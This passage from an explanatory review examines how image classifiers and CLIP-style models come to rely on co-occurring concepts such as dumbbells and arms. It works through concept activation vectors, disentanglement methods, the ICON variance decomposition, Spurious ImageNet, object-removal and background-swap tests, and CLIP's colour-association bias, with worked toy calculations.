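The same network thus appears entangled or not depending on the images and the method. At r = 1 the regression also fails, because no image shows one object without the other. The regression separates only labelled concepts, so if gyms appear with dumbbells and nobody has labelled the gyms, the dumbbell direction will partly represent gyms.

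These errors carry over to TCAV. Suppose the dumbbell score is 2x_d, so the network ignores arms. Along the covariance CAV for arms, the score rises at a rate of 2r/√(1 + r²), which is 1.15 at r = 0.7 and 0.10 at r = 0.05. Both rates are positive, so the TCAV score for arms is 1 in both cases.

### Red triangles and striped triangles

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied correlated concepts in artificial images that each contain four shapes in various colours and textures. They call a concept activation vector (CAV) entangled with a second concept if every image with that concept lies further along the CAV than every image without it. This definition describes the CAV, and the network itself may still represent the two concepts separately.

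Networks were trained on three versions of the data. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could be other colours too. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine between the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, it was close to the cosine between two CAVs for the same concept.

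Nicolson and colleagues take cosines like these to show how the network associates concepts, but the example images could have produced much of the effect. By their description, the examples for "red" contained only red elements, in shapes that occur in the dataset. In the second version, the examples for "red" would therefore show only red triangles. In the third, the examples for "red" and "triangle" show the same kinds of objects, so the two CAVs would nearly coincide in any network. Measuring all three networks with the same images, including red squares and blue triangles, would show how much of the effect comes from what the networks learned rather than from the choice of examples.

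Nicolson and colleagues then examined the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on stripes and triangles. In the first version, only these two concepts had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so they conclude that it probably did not use red and that the score was misleading.

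This is plausible, but accuracy alone doesn't prove it. Because only triangles could be red in this version, a red striped shape was always a striped triangle. A network could have treated red as extra evidence for a striped triangle without making any mistakes, just as arms can add to a dumbbell score without changing the answer. A red striped square would test this, but the data contained none.

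The choice of comparison images also affects the results. Nicolson and colleagues applied CAVs to a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. With random comparison images, probes for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images labelled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60% and 75%, but the CAV for "regular vascular structures" then had a positive cosine similarity only with the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures" (0.11). This pattern disappeared with random comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two CAVs were similar because they shared a comparison set, and they decline to interpret the TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

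An arm CAV could have the same problem. It might separate people from scenery if the comparison images were landscapes, but it would have to rely more on the arms themselves if they were people whose arms are out of view. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking that the cosines between related concepts make sense before interpreting a TCAV score. They also recommend testing several layers, because scores from different layers can contradict one another. In one of their networks, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next.

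### Forcing the directions apart

If correlated examples make CAVs too similar, one remedy is to penalise the similarity. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together in its pictures of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. The study uses covariance-style CAVs, for which the derivation above predicts the strongest effect.

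Their method trains all the CAVs together and minimises

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the directions fit the concept labels. Each row of C is one CAV, so CCᵀ contains the cosine for every pair. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is smallest when all the CAVs are at right angles to each other. The constant α sets the weight of this term. A variant penalizes chosen pairs, such as beard and necktie, more heavily than others.

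Erogullari and colleagues tested this on two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18. Besides CelebA, they used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made of interchangeable parts, and introduced a correlation between beaks and tails. Of the birds with a given type of beak, 70% had one particular tail and 15% had each of the two other tails. For both datasets, the CAVs ended up at or near right angles to each other.

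To check that the directions still detected their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept lies further along the CAV than a random image without it. On average, AUROC fell only slightly, after an initial rise in most experiments. The change varied between concepts, with "pale skin" gaining the most in one network and "young" losing the most. AUROC dropped steeply when α was very large, and they note that the penalty alone would probably produce random directions at right angles to each other.

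The AUROC results show that similar original CAVs did not make the two concepts inseparable. A later review in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) states that beard and necktie cannot be told apart from the representation alone. This doesn't follow from similar CAVs, which can also arise when the network stores the concepts separately. AUROC isn't conclusive either, because a direction that mainly detects men would also score well for neckties. Calculating AUROC among bearded men only would be a better check.

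Steering tests whether a direction controls the intended concept. Erogullari and colleagues used a generative model, trained on CelebA, that encodes a portrait as a list of numbers and turns the numbers back into a picture. They moved the encoding along the necktie direction, using both the original and the corrected CAV. Both added a necktie, but the original also added moustaches and glasses, which the corrected one largely avoided. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without a count of how often each change occurred.

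In their test on removing a shortcut, they added a printed timestamp to 40% of the portraits labelled blond and to 0.5% of the others, so that a VGG16 network would learn to use it as evidence for blond hair. They also placed a white box in half of the pictures with a timestamp and in 10% of those without, so that the box and the timestamp were correlated. After training, they corrected the network by subtracting the part of its activations that lay along the timestamp's concept activation vector (CAV).

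Before the correction, the network did poorly when every test picture had a timestamp. Correcting with the original CAV helped slightly on these pictures but substantially reduced accuracy on clean ones, presumably because it also removed useful information. After correction with the right-angled CAV, the network performed well on both sets. Heat maps for this CAV focused on the timestamp, while those for the original CAV also highlighted the box.

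### Whether the right angles belong to the network

These tests show that the corrected directions can be more useful, but not that the network itself uses them to represent the concepts. The penalty would push CAVs towards right angles in any network, and a layer with many more dimensions than concepts nearly always has room for them to reach right angles. Reaching them is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores the concepts.

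Suppose the correction turns both CAVs by the same amount until they are at right angles. In the idealised layer from earlier, this recovers u and v exactly if the network stores dumbbells and arms at right angles with equal strength, whatever the correlation in the examples (short of r = 1).

But a measured cosine of 0.5 can have at least two causes. The network's directions may be at right angles while the concepts have a correlation of 0.27 in the examples. Or the concepts may be uncorrelated in the examples, and the network's directions may be 60 degrees apart. In the second case, the original CAVs were correct, and the correction turns each one 15 degrees away from the direction the network uses. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the angle.

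Even when the network stores the concepts at right angles, the correction can give the wrong directions. If the arm signal is three times as strong as the dumbbell signal and r = 0.7, both CAVs are closer to the arm direction than to the dumbbell direction. Rotating them apart by equal amounts until they are at 90 degrees leaves each about 26 degrees from its true direction. A regression on both concepts gives the correct directions in all three cases, if the layer is linear and enough images show one object without the other.

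The right angles are partly a result of the method, which matters for a claim about shared representation. This may not matter to someone who only wants to remove a timestamp, as long as accuracy improves.

### Dividing a layer's variance among the concepts

Rane and colleagues also measure all the labelled concepts together, but without requiring the concepts' directions to be at right angles. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the class label and an unexplained remainder. The shares add up to 1.

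ICON starts with partial least squares, which finds a weighted mix of the labels and a weighted mix of the activations that vary together as much as possible. It removes what this pair explains and looks for the next pair, stopping when a new one would add less than 1%. Within each pair, ICON ranks the labels by weight. It credits the top label with all the variance that label can explain, the second with only what it adds, and so on.

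This order determines which concept is credited with the variance that correlated concepts share. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be determined from the data, and they credit the shared variance to the strongest concept to reduce false alarms. The consequences are easiest to see with a single score and two labels, dumbbells and arms, with r = 0.7. For this case, the table compares ICON with the Shapley method, which averages a concept's contribution over every possible order.

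| Score | ICON: dumbbell, arm | Shapley: dumbbell, arm |
|---|---|---|
| x_d | 100%, 0% | 76%, 24% |
| x_d + 0.9x_a | 87%, 13% | 52%, 48% |
| x_d + 1.1x_a | 14%, 86% | 49%, 51% |

In the first row, the network does not use arms. ICON correctly gives them a share of zero, while the Shapley method wrongly gives them a share. In the other rows, the network relies on both objects about equally. ICON gives most of the share to whichever has the slightly stronger effect, so a small change in the network can raise an object's share from 13% to 86%. At r = 0.95, the arm's share in the second row would be only 2%. A network may therefore rely on a concept with a low ICON share if that concept is closely correlated with a stronger one.

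### How ICON performed with known answers

To compare methods, Rane and colleagues generated simple images from known causes and trained 90 networks on them. Of 100 candidate concepts, only 15 affected the images, so the other 85 had a true importance of zero. The researchers measured each cause's importance by how much of a layer's variance it accounted for. They gave every method 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

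The error was the share of total importance that a method assigned to the wrong concepts. Two layers before the class score, ICON's error was 0.34, against 0.52 for the best alternative. In the next layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.39. At the class score, a regression-based measure did slightly better than ICON, at 0.14 against 0.15. Some irrelevant concepts were correlated with ones that did affect the images. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON gave them hardly changed.

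ICON still misplaced between a fifth and a third of the importance in the inner layers. The simulation also suits ICON's rule of giving shared variance to the stronger concept. This was usually right because the causes that affected the images were independent of one another and the correlated extras had no effect. The test doesn't cover a network that relies on two correlated objects, as one might with dumbbells and arms.

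Ordinary regression, which also considers all concepts jointly, did not become more misleading as the correlation rose, but even at zero correlation its coefficients gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did. With 30 concepts and 500 images, the joint regression from the derivation may therefore be too imprecise to use directly.

### False alarms in a skin-lesion network

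A second test used photographs of skin lesions and VGG16 networks trained to classify them. Rane and colleagues added an artificial mark, resembling the view through a microscope lens, to some of the melanoma pictures. One network was trained without the mark. For the others, the mark appeared in 10% to 90% of the melanoma training pictures, and the more often it appeared, the more their accuracy depended on it. ICON's figure for the mark, measured at the class scores, also rose, from about 0% to 43%.

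The researchers then examined the clean network, without changing it, using sets of test pictures in which the mark was increasingly common among melanomas, so that its correlation with the class rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the network's last two layers, ICON assigned the mark less than 1% of the importance in every set. Linear probes assigned it more as the correlation rose, reaching 12%. The two types of CAV also gave the mark high scores, which shifted as the test pictures changed.

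The percentages are shares of a total divided among nine marks and nine disease classes, so an equal division would give each about 6%. The probe's 12% is therefore a moderate false alarm, but only if the score is taken as evidence of reliance. A probe can also predict the mark by recognising melanoma, which appears with it in the test pictures.

Rane and colleagues assume the true importance is zero because the mark did not appear in the network's training data. This is reasonable but not certain, since an unfamiliar mark can change a network's scores, for instance by covering part of the picture. One could check the assumption by adding the mark to the same pictures and measuring the clean network's scores.

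A further test added a timestamp that none of the networks had seen in training. It appeared mostly alongside the microscope mark, which the network being tested had learned to use. ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while the score from classifier-based CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11% across sets of pictures.

### What ICON leaves open

Rane and colleagues name three limitations of ICON. It assumes that the activations change in proportion to the concepts, so it can underestimate a concept stored in a more complicated form. It can't identify concepts that nobody has labelled. It also can't show whether the unexplained share comes from missing labels or from concepts stored in more complicated forms. In the skin-lesion networks, this share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer examined, so the comparisons between marks apply to the remaining 20% or less.

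For a dumbbell classifier, the class label would stand for the dumbbell, and ICON would divide the shared variance between the label and arms. If nearly all the test photographs with arms were also dumbbell photographs, ICON might attribute to the class an effect that comes partly from arms. Adding photographs of dumbbells without arms and of people with empty hands would lower the correlation and make the division depend less on ICON's rule.

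Rane and colleagues recommend separately testing any concept that ICON identifies, and they did so for a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. The network's accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they retrained it on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%.

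## What classifiers do when the two objects are separated

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on arms to recognise dumbbells is to show it each without the other. It can then label an arm alone as a dumbbell (a false alarm) or fail to recognise a dumbbell alone (a miss).

Either failure can occur without the other. With the same threshold of 1.5, the toy rule d + 2a produces both misses and false alarms, 3 × d × a produces only misses, and 2d + a produces neither, although it still relies on arms. A rule of 2d + 2a would produce only false alarms, because either object alone scores 2.

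### Searching ImageNet for false alarms

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for things that trigger a class by themselves. They start from the weighted sum that gives the class score. For each training photograph of a class, they list the contributions of the 2,048 units, w_k1 φ_1(x), w_k2 φ_2(x) and so on. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most from photograph to photograph, each at right angles to the others. This splits the score into components:

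f_k(x) = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + … + α_D(x) + constant

Here α_l(x) is how much component l raises or lowers the score, compared with the average training photograph of class k. A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the photographs, such as hummingbirds at a feeder.

For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance and visualised each by raising α_l instead of the whole class score. They kept the ten components whose visualisations got the highest probability for the class. The network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

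A machine-learning researcher then examined these ten components for every class. For each component, the researcher saw the picture, the five training photographs where the component's value was highest, and heat maps of the regions that contributed to it. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. A second person checked the 337 marked components and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

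The count depends on the criteria. Singla and Feizi earlier reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but they did not require that a feature be enough to trigger the class. They inspected the five units that contributed most to each class on average, and these often responded to nearly the same photographs. This overlap may be why their search found no spurious features for hummingbirds or dumbbells.

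### The feeder without the hummingbird

For hummingbirds, the second component produced a picture of a red feeder with no bird. To test whether real photographs have the same effect, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, by the value of this component. They checked the top 625 photographs that the ResNet-50 classified as hummingbirds. Of these, 77 contained no hummingbird, and three other classifiers made the same mistake. Many of the 77 showed red flowers, because OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders. The researchers therefore added photographs of feeders from Flickr. For freight cars, whose spurious feature is graffiti, the same search gave 179 photographs.

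None of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is correct for an empty feeder, so "hummingbird" is a reasonable guess for a classifier that has to pick one. But some of the photographs show a bee on the feeder, and the classifiers still answered "hummingbird" even though "bee" is one of the classes.

They also used a diffusion model to add a spurious feature to a photograph, steering it to raise both the component and the class probability while staying close to the original. The network classified one photograph as a stone wall with a probability of 0.93, but as a freight car with a probability of 0.95 after graffiti was added. The prediction changed to the intended class in all 20 published examples, which also covered fireboats, flagpoles and hard discs.

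This is close to a direct test of reliance, but the program was also raising the class probability directly, and less visible changes to the image could account for part of the effect.

### How to read the Spurious ImageNet score

To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues turned the photographs mentioned earlier, 75 for each of 100 spurious features, into a test called Spurious ImageNet. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature but not the class object. A network's score for a class is the probability that it assigns a higher class probability to a random held-out ImageNet photograph of the object than to a random photograph with only the feature. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network's overall score is the average over the 100 classes.

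| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
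| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |

ImageNet-1k, the usual version, has 1,000 classes, and the larger ImageNet-21k has about 21,000. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised the score of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, from 0.803 to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, so a network trained on it learns to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. But ImageNet-21k also has more photographs, so the extra classes may not explain the whole gain.

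Further training to adapt the network to the standard 1,000 classes removes some of the benefit. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 before this step. Some classes also remain difficult after pre-training. An adapted network can score as low as 0.5 on bakery, flagpole, wing and pole.

The researchers took the top-ranked photographs for each component and kept only those for which at least two of four classifiers already wrongly predicted the class. Because of this selection, the score doesn't measure how often a network would misclassify a photograph of a feeder in ordinary use.

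The selection may also put some networks at a disadvantage. One of the four classifiers was ConvNeXt-B, a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L, and networks of the same design probably share many errors. This could help explain why ConvNeXt-L scores lower than ViT-B when both were trained only on ImageNet-1k, even though ConvNeXt-L is more accurate. This disadvantage is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of pre-training, since ViT-B also improved and none of the four classifiers was a vision transformer.

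Neuhaus and colleagues also ran a small check without using a network to choose the images. They collected ten photographs each of hummingbird feeders, of buildings or canals without a gondola, and of US flags without a flagpole. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave the wrong class they expected for 6, 8 and 7 of them, respectively. That is 21 out of 30, a high rate, but the check covers only three classes and the network with the lowest score in the table.

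A high score can also hide false alarms, because it depends only on which photographs get the higher probability. Suppose every photograph of a quill gets a probability of 0.9 for "quill" and every page of handwriting gets 0.6. The score is then a perfect 1, yet the network classifies every page as a quill. Similarly, the pre-trained ConvNeXt-L has a score of 0.93 for quill, but it classified most of the 75 pages of handwriting as quills. The share is 71% in the paper's text and 76% in a caption, but in the predictions Neuhaus and colleagues print for each page, "quill" is the top prediction for 62 pages, or 83%.

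For puck the score is only 0.69, and all 75 photographs of ice-hockey players without a puck were classified as pucks. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck is, because pucks are tiny in the training photographs and sometimes not visible. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) also link object size to reliance on spurious cues. They picked 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious cues and found that the objects in them were smaller and less central than those in a ten-class comparison set.

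### What sets off "dumbbell"

In the supplement to the published version, Neuhaus and colleagues give the spurious feature of each class in the test a short label. The label for dumbbell is "athlete", though they use the word "arms" for hair spray, pole and potter's wheel. They apparently thought the whole person better described what the dumbbell photographs have in common.

The labels are coarse, as they acknowledge. Most photographs of athletes include arms, so the arms could still be affecting the dumbbell score, but so could the clothing, the pose or the gym. Covering the arms in these photographs and measuring the score again would help show whether the arms matter.

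The result goes further than the 2015 pictures because several classifiers labeled real photographs without dumbbells as "dumbbell". It supports a link between dumbbells and the people who lift them, which is broader than the link to arms that Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested. How common such errors are remains unknown because of how the photographs were selected.

The list of classes partly explains these errors. About a third of the 100 features are people or parts of people, such as gymnasts for "balance beam" and babies for "cradle". Because ImageNet has few classes for people, a photograph of an athlete with empty hands often has no correct class, and "dumbbell" may be a reasonable guess. A network could still show uncertainty by giving every class a low probability, and this would improve its score.

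### Taking one object out of the picture

Testing whether a classifier misses an object when its usual companion is absent requires pictures of the object without that companion. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) created such pictures by editing photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 labelled object classes and an outline of every object. The researchers removed one object at a time and used a second network to fill the gap. They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because larger gaps are hard to fill convincingly. The classifier they tested was based on VGG-19 and scored each of the 80 classes separately, so a high score for "keyboard" did not in itself lower the score for "monitor".

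Suppose that a photograph shows a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse. The keyboard is still there after the monitor or the mouse has gone, so either of these edits should leave a higher keyboard score than removing the keyboard does. Shetty and colleagues count a violation whenever

lowest keyboard score with another object removed < keyboard score with the keyboard removed

In 34% of the photographs, averaged over the classes, the network found more evidence for an object in a picture without it than in a picture with it. Using the average score over the other edits instead of the lowest reduced the figure to 24%. For example, the network often failed to recognise a keyboard without a monitor nearby.

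The toy scores show which kinds of reliance this test detects. Under d + 2a, the score is 1 without the arm and 2 without the dumbbell, which is a violation. Under 2d + a and 2d + d × a, there is no violation because the dumbbell contributes more. The test can therefore distinguish between rules that produce the same class visualisation. But it doesn't detect 3 × d × a, because removing either object leaves a score of 0, which doesn't count as a violation. A network with this rule would still miss every dumbbell shown without an arm.

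The 34% figure can therefore leave out some serious reliance on context. It can also include errors unrelated to context, since a badly filled gap might lower a score by itself. The 24% figure is less sensitive to a single bad edit.

Shetty and colleagues also ran a test with unedited photographs. They trained one classifier on all their training photographs and another only on those with at least two objects, then tested both on photographs with a single object. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 when a classifier ranks every photograph with an object above every photograph without it. The first classifier reached 0.62 and the second 0.58.

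On photographs with several objects, the two classifiers scored 0.57 and 0.55. The classifier that had never seen an object alone therefore scored about 0.04 lower than the other on single objects and 0.02 lower on groups. Some of this gap must come from its smaller training set, 30,000 photographs instead of 39,000. The effect is much milder than the violations suggest. Both classifiers even did better on single objects than on groups, perhaps because an object photographed alone tends to be large and clear.

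The study takes its title from another task, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. It scores the network by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover. For roads, the score was 0.86 in the 258 test pictures with a car and 0.68 in the 149 without. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 with a car and 0.40 without. Streets without cars may differ in other ways, but editing a car out of a picture also caused errors. In one example, the network then marked a sidewalk where there was none.

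### Objects on the wrong background

Objects also tend to appear with particular backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut the object out of each test photograph and pasted it onto the background of another.

Cutting and pasting leaves traces that can cause errors on their own, so the researchers made two versions of the images. One took the new background from a photograph of the same class, and the other took it from a photograph of a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with a same-class background, and 76.3% of those with a random-class background. The class of the background therefore accounts for only 6 of the 20 percentage points lost between the originals and the random-class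 version.

This difference ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine broad classes. They looked for an explanation in the number of photographs and in how finely the classes were divided, but found none.

Two of their figures are higher but need more careful interpretation. In a deliberate search for worst cases, they found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class, and that one insect background did this for 52% of the objects that were not insects. They also estimate that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly. This estimate counts every photograph that a network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly with the object on a random background, so it includes errors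 caused by the pasting.

Photographs from wildlife cameras can test this without any editing. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from twenty camera traps, which take a photograph when something warm or moving passes. Networks trained on a few locations did poorly at new ones, especially at naming the animal. A fixed camera shows almost the same background in every picture, so a network can easily learn to treat the vegetation at one spot as evidence for the animals that live there. Neuhaus and colleagues cite the study for a related example, in which a network fails to recognise a cow on a beach because there is no grass.

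A new location changes more than the background, though. Beery and colleagues also mention lighting. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same photographs to test a model designed to work across regions, adds motion blur, animals partly hidden by plants and animals too close to the camera to the list of difficulties. The poor results show that moving a classifier to a new place is risky, but they don't show how many of its errors were due to the missing background.

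### A graded test from 2026

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and pasted in other objects that were more or less closely related to the original one. They define the distance between classes i and j from the weights in a classifier's last layer:

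D_ij = 1 − cos(w_i, w_j)

They rescale these distances and average them over ten classifiers. By this measure, hens are close to other birds.

Accuracy fell in every network as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. Reliance on backgrounds has therefore persisted through several changes in network design. The six networks in the main comparison all use designs from 2021 or earlier, so the newest networks may rely on backgrounds less.

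They also tested objects and backgrounds separately. With the object on a plain black, white or noisy background, accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, so the networks still recognised most of the objects they had recognised before. With the object removed, the six networks named its class in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object, roughly nine times the share expected by chance. Traces of the object around the filled gap could have helped, but the surroundings probably explain most of these results.

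One objection is that the distances come from classifier weights, so some of the decline with distance may follow from how distance is defined. A background that moves the activations towards the weights for "duck" also raises the score of any class whose weights point in a similar direction. Bersch and colleagues repeated the analysis with distances from networks that had learned their features without ImageNet's class labels, adding only a simple classifier on top, and the decline remained. Distances based on the meaning of the class names gave different curves. The result therefore concerns similarity as image classifiers learn it, not how odd a combination would seem to a person.

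The decline is an average over many backgrounds, and accuracy rose with distance for some of them. Such rises were more common with human environments than with nature scenes, perhaps because nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. Dumbbells usually appear in human environments, so the average decline may not apply to them.

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one network, ViT-B/16, which combines information from the image patches into a summary. Its last layer normally classifies the image from this summary alone, but they also applied that layer to each patch to see which class it would assign. Most of the additional errors at larger distances occurred when few patches were assigned to the object's class.

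In other errors, many patches indicated the correct class. Over the final layers, the patches increasingly favoured the object, but at the last layer the summary moved away from it. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although this was measured on the same images used to develop the method. In these errors, the object and the background were separable inside the network, but the final answer did not use the difference.

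### Why ordinary test accuracy hides both failures

Developers usually test a classifier on photographs from the same source as its training data, so objects that appear together in training also appear together in testing. Suppose that 80% of the dumbbell photographs in a test show an arm and that the network misclassifies every dumbbell shown without one. Its accuracy on the dumbbell class drops by 20 percentage points, but with 1,000 classes of equal size its overall accuracy drops by only 0.02 points. Someone who checked the dumbbell class separately might still attribute the errors to the dumbbell's similarity to the barbell.

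False alarms can leave test accuracy unchanged, because a photograph of an empty feeder or an athlete with empty hands is in the test only if it also shows one of the 1,000 objects. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that developers can't find such errors by monitoring test accuracy and are likely to notice them only once the classifier is in use.

Relying on spurious features can even raise a network's test accuracy. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the spurious components from the scores of their ResNet-50, its test accuracy fell by 0.6 points. They attribute several of the new errors to classes such as puck and balance beam, whose object is often not visible in the cropped test photographs. Before the change, the network's answer of "puck" was counted as correct even when no puck was visible.

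Networks with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how much they rely on context. Two of the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested classified 95.6% and 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, but the random background lowered the accuracy of one by 11.9 points and the other by 6.0. In the table above, ResNet-101 is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 but has a much lower score. More accurate networks tended to be less affected in both studies, so accuracy partly predicts reliance on context, but not well enough to replace a test with separated objects.

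### Context in human vision

People also use context. Shetty and colleagues cite studies in which it helped people recognise objects faster, for example in low-resolution images. They add, plausibly but without testing it, that people have little trouble recognising a keyboard without a monitor or a monitor without a keyboard.

Spurious ImageNet doesn't allow a fair comparison between classifiers and people. It included a photograph only if two people agreed that the class object was absent, which excluded any photograph that misled either of them. They could also look for as long as they liked, and context probably helps people most when an object is hard to see.

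In Case 3, the arm's best weight depends on the quality of the photograph. When the correlation between dumbbells and arms is 0.7, the formula gives a weight of 0.01 for a sharp photograph (error variance v = 0.01) and 0.46 for a poor one (v = 1). An observer who can judge the quality of each photograph should therefore nearly ignore the arm when the dumbbell is clear and rely on it when the dumbbell is blurred.

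The linear model in Case 3 can't do this because it applies the same two weights to every photograph. A deep network could in principle learn to do it, but the bee on the feeder suggests that the classifiers tested so far don't always do it, at least if the bee was easy to see. A fair test would show people and networks the same photographs of bare dumbbells and empty-handed athletes, both sharp and blurred, and give people only a brief look at each.

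## Co-occurrence in models trained on images and text

ImageNet's class list has no entry for arms. Many newer models learn instead from photographs paired with captions, mostly from the web. A caption can contain any word, so these models can learn the word "arm". A photograph captioned "man raising his arm" can teach them that arms also occur without dumbbells.

However, captions leave out much of what a photograph shows. Someone who posts a picture of a weightlifter may write "dumbbell curls for beginners" and not mention the arm, because any reader can see it. *DOS* (2025), a study of image generators, reports that over 63% of the captions in one training collection contain fewer than three noun chunks (nouns with the words attached to them, such as "a red bicycle"). When a caption names only one or two things, a model can still learn to associate those words with everything else in the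 picture.

### How contrastive training links words to pictures

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a photograph x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a text encoder turns a caption t into a list ψ(t) of the same length. Training takes a batch of N photographs with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each photograph matches its own caption better than the others. In the notation of Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, the match between photograph i and caption j is

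m_ij = φ(x_i) · ψ(t_j) / T

where T is a constant that sets how much small differences count. The error to reduce is

− (1/N) Σ_i ln( e^(m_ii) / Σ_j e^(m_ij) ) − (1/N) Σ_j ln( e^(m_jj) / Σ_i e^(m_ij) )

The first part is low when each photograph picks out its own caption, and the second when each caption picks out its own photograph.

Co-occurrence affects what the model learns because training compares only the photographs and captions in the same batch. Suppose one photograph shows a man lifting a dumbbell in a gym, with the caption "dumbbell curls", and the others show cats, streets and food. The arm, the mirrors and the gym floor distinguish this photograph as well as the dumbbell does, so strengthening the match between "dumbbell" and any of these reduces the error.

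If the batch also contains a photograph of a man waving, a link between "dumbbell" and arms makes the caption "dumbbell curls" match that photograph too, which increases the second part of the error. Arms often appear without dumbbells, as they do in ImageNet, so training often corrects this link. It corrects links to gyms or gripping hands less often, because these seldom appear without weights.

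A trained CLIP model can classify photographs without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares each photograph with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dumbbell", and chooses the class whose caption matches best. The strength of the match takes the place of the class score.

### Purple lemons

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, tested CLIP on 494 pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. The task was to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ..." with one of five colours. CLIP was right 92.9% of the time when a picture showed a single object, but only 1.1% of the time when it showed two, far below the 20% expected from guessing. With two objects, it chose the other object's colour 93.2% of the time, such as purple for a lemon shown with an eggplant.

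Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They suggest that CLIP treats both the picture and the sentence as unordered bags of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, so adding "purple" matches more of the remaining concepts than adding "yellow" does.

A small calculation shows that this explanation can work. Let L, Y, E and P be four directions at right angles, standing for lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple. A picture of both objects is L + Y + E + P. Suppose that each word includes its usual companion at strength c, so that "lemon" is L + cY, "yellow" is Y + cL and "purple" is P + cE. CLIP scales every list to length 1, so the match depends on the cosine. With c = 0.5, the cosines are:

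| Picture | "yellow lemon" | "purple lemon" |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon alone | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Lemon and eggplant | 0.71 | 0.95 |

If c is 0, both phrases match the second picture equally well, at 0.71, so the scores would give the model no basis for choosing between the two colours.

Yamada and colleagues tested CLIP on pictures of fruits and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon. CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the colour of the other object in the picture 51.7% of the time. Its bias towards the other object's colour therefore depends on the association it learned between an object and its usual colour.

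These results suggest a shared representation, because the word "purple" also partly stands for the eggplant, but they don't show that the two concepts are inseparable. CLIP still named the unnatural colour of a single object about 80% of the time, so it can tell an object's colour from its kind, but it fails to keep track of which colour belongs to which object.

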